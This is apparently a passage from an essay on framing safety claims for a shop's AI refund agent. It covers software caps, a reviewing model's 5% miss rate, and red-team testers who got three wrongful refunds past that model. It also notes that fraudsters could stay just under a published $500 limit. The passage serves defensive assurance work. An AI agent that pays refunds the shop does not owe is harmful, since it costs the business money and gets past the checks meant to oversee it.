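The first entry should name a harm rather than the system's job. Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. A requirement that the car move into the correct lane before a turn describes its job. A safety requirement would forbid the car from crossing a lane boundary if that would make other road users brake, accelerate or swerve too hard. For the shop, the entry should be "the agent pays refunds that the shop doesn't owe" rather than "the agent issues refunds up to $500".

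Khlaaf uses the concept of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars to specify the conditions of use, since nobody can assess the risks of a model that people might use for anything. The shop's claim could cover only refund requests emailed in English, excluding phone calls and other languages until someone had tested them.

Attack effort means how hard the testers tried to fool the model. It should include how many people took part, how long they had, whether they saw the model's verdicts and whether they could try again.

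"Not measured" is an acceptable entry anywhere on the form, and it is more useful than leaving a part out because the reader then knows that the team considered the question. Teams should also be free to add parts. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, since a safety case should change with the system and its context. A form that people fill in without thinking would have the same problem.

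### Rewriting "refunds are deterministically limited"

Suppose the shop's website advertises that "refunds are deterministically limited". Strictly, this means only that the same input always produces the same result, but a customer or an insurer would probably take it to mean that the agent can't lose much money.

For a fuller claim, suppose the shop has done the checks in the next table, the earlier estimates also hold for refunds alone, and the reviewing model has not changed since its tests.

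| Part | The shop's claim |
|---|---|
| Harm and boundary | The customer-service agent pays refunds that the shop doesn't owe. The claim covers refund requests by email in English. It doesn't cover leaks of customer data or refunds that staff issue by hand. |
| Reach | Every refund from the agent goes through the gateway. On 1 December 2026, staff tried to pay from the agent's server by other routes, and the payment provider refused. |
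| Code | A programmer who hadn't written the rules read the code. The rules stopped 200 out of 200 randomly drawn requests that they should stop, and also test refunds of $501, $1,000 and $4,000. Nobody has proved the code correct. |
| Coverage | The rules block refunds over $500, refunds that would take the day's total over $2,000, and refunds for orders missing from the database. They address about 80% of past harmful requests. They can't detect a false report of damage, and the total resets at midnight. |
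| Settings | On 1 December 2026, staff sent live requests that broke each limit, and no money left the bank account. They repeat this every week. |
| Model | It missed 10 of 200 past harmful requests, or 5% (95% confidence interval: 2.4% to 9.0%). Two testers with two days and unlimited retries got three wrongful refunds past it, all under $500. |
| Shared causes | The rules and the model have separate settings and logins, and they read the amount from different sources. Nobody has tested whether the payment provider rejects duplicate refunds. |
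| Expiry | The claim lapses after six months. It lapses earlier if the shop changes either AI model, the rules, the agent's tools, the currency or the payment provider, or discovers a refund that the rules should have stopped. |
| Remaining doubt | About 2.4% of harmful requests may get through, or 29% if the model catches nothing. These figures assume a 10% chance of faulty rules and a 1% chance of a shared fault. The shop's owner accepts this risk. |

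The daily cap limits the size of the loss. If the cap works, the agent can't pay out more than $2,000 in a calendar day, or $4,000 in a short period spanning midnight, even if the reviewing model misses everything.

The model's miss rate supports only an estimate of how often wrongful refunds get through. Across the model's confidence interval, the 2.4% could be about 1.7% to 3.5%, before allowing for doubt about the other judgments. The three refunds that the testers obtained also suggest that the estimate won't hold against a determined fraudster, in which case the shop depends on the cap.

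For its website, the shop needs something much shorter:

> Software rules limit our refund agent to $500 per refund and $2,000 per day, and we confirmed that both limits were working on the live system on 1 December 2026. Within those limits, the agent can still pay refunds that we don't owe. A separate AI check missed 10 of 200 harmful requests in our tests, and it may miss more from skilled fraudsters.

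This version leaves out the shared causes and the conditions for expiry, so the shop should link to the full claim or offer it on request. It also leaves out the word "deterministically", which loses no information because a reader who cares about repeatability can learn more from the date of the live check.

The shop might prefer not to publish the $500 limit, because fraudsters who know it can ask for $499. The daily cap is safer to disclose, since it limits the loss even if fraudsters know about it. Safety engineers usually want to share as much as possible, while security engineers often have good reasons to withhold details. The shop could give the full claim to an insurer in confidence.

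### Whether people would use such claims

One objection is that a nine-part claim is too long. Safety engineers have had the same problem with safety cases, which can become lengthy. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2008 criticism of "shelf-ware", meaning safety cases that nobody uses once they are finished. They also warn against "paper safety", in which a document is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision.

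The shop's full claim fits on about a page, and most readers need only the public version. Staff would most often need the settings and expiry entries, some of which software could fill in. The evidence is the expensive part. Collecting 200 realistic harmful requests and paying two testers could cost a small shop more than it is likely to lose, especially with a $2,000 daily cap. Such a shop could reasonably write "not measured" for the model and rely on the cap, but this would be harder to justify for a hospital or a bank.

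A short claim can still be paper safety. An employee could copy last month's date into the settings entry without running the check. A claim is much harder to fake if it refers to a dated log entry and a matching bank record, because an auditor can compare the two.

The other objection is commercial. If one supplier admits that its reviewing model missed 5% of harmful requests and another advertises that its model "blocks 99% of attacks", many buyers will choose the second, even if its safeguard is weaker.

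Suppose the 99% comes from 100 attempts, one of which succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for that miss rate runs from almost zero to 5.4%, which overlaps with the interval of 2.4% to 9.0% for the supplier that admitted to a 5% miss rate. If the first supplier's cases came from skilled testers and the second's from a public list of old attacks, the safeguard with the worse score could well be the better one. A buyer who sees only the two headline figures cannot know this. Khlaaf similarly argues that safety terms can give people a false sense of safety when companies use them loosely.

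Some evidence suggests that openness can help a company's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for relatively strong transparency, and ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly for its varied work with outside testers. However, the index measures the opinion of expert reviewers, who may value candor more than customers do, so it is weak evidence about what a company choosing a refund agent would buy.

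The commercial objection is therefore strongest when only one supplier publishes its doubts. It is much weaker if buyers send every supplier the same form, because the supplier advertising 99% would then have to state how many tests it ran and how much effort went into the attacks, or write "not measured". Large customers and insurers could ask for this now. Regulators can go further. In Britain's offshore energy industry, regulations from 1992 require operators to produce safety cases, so no operator can gain an advantage by declining to write one.
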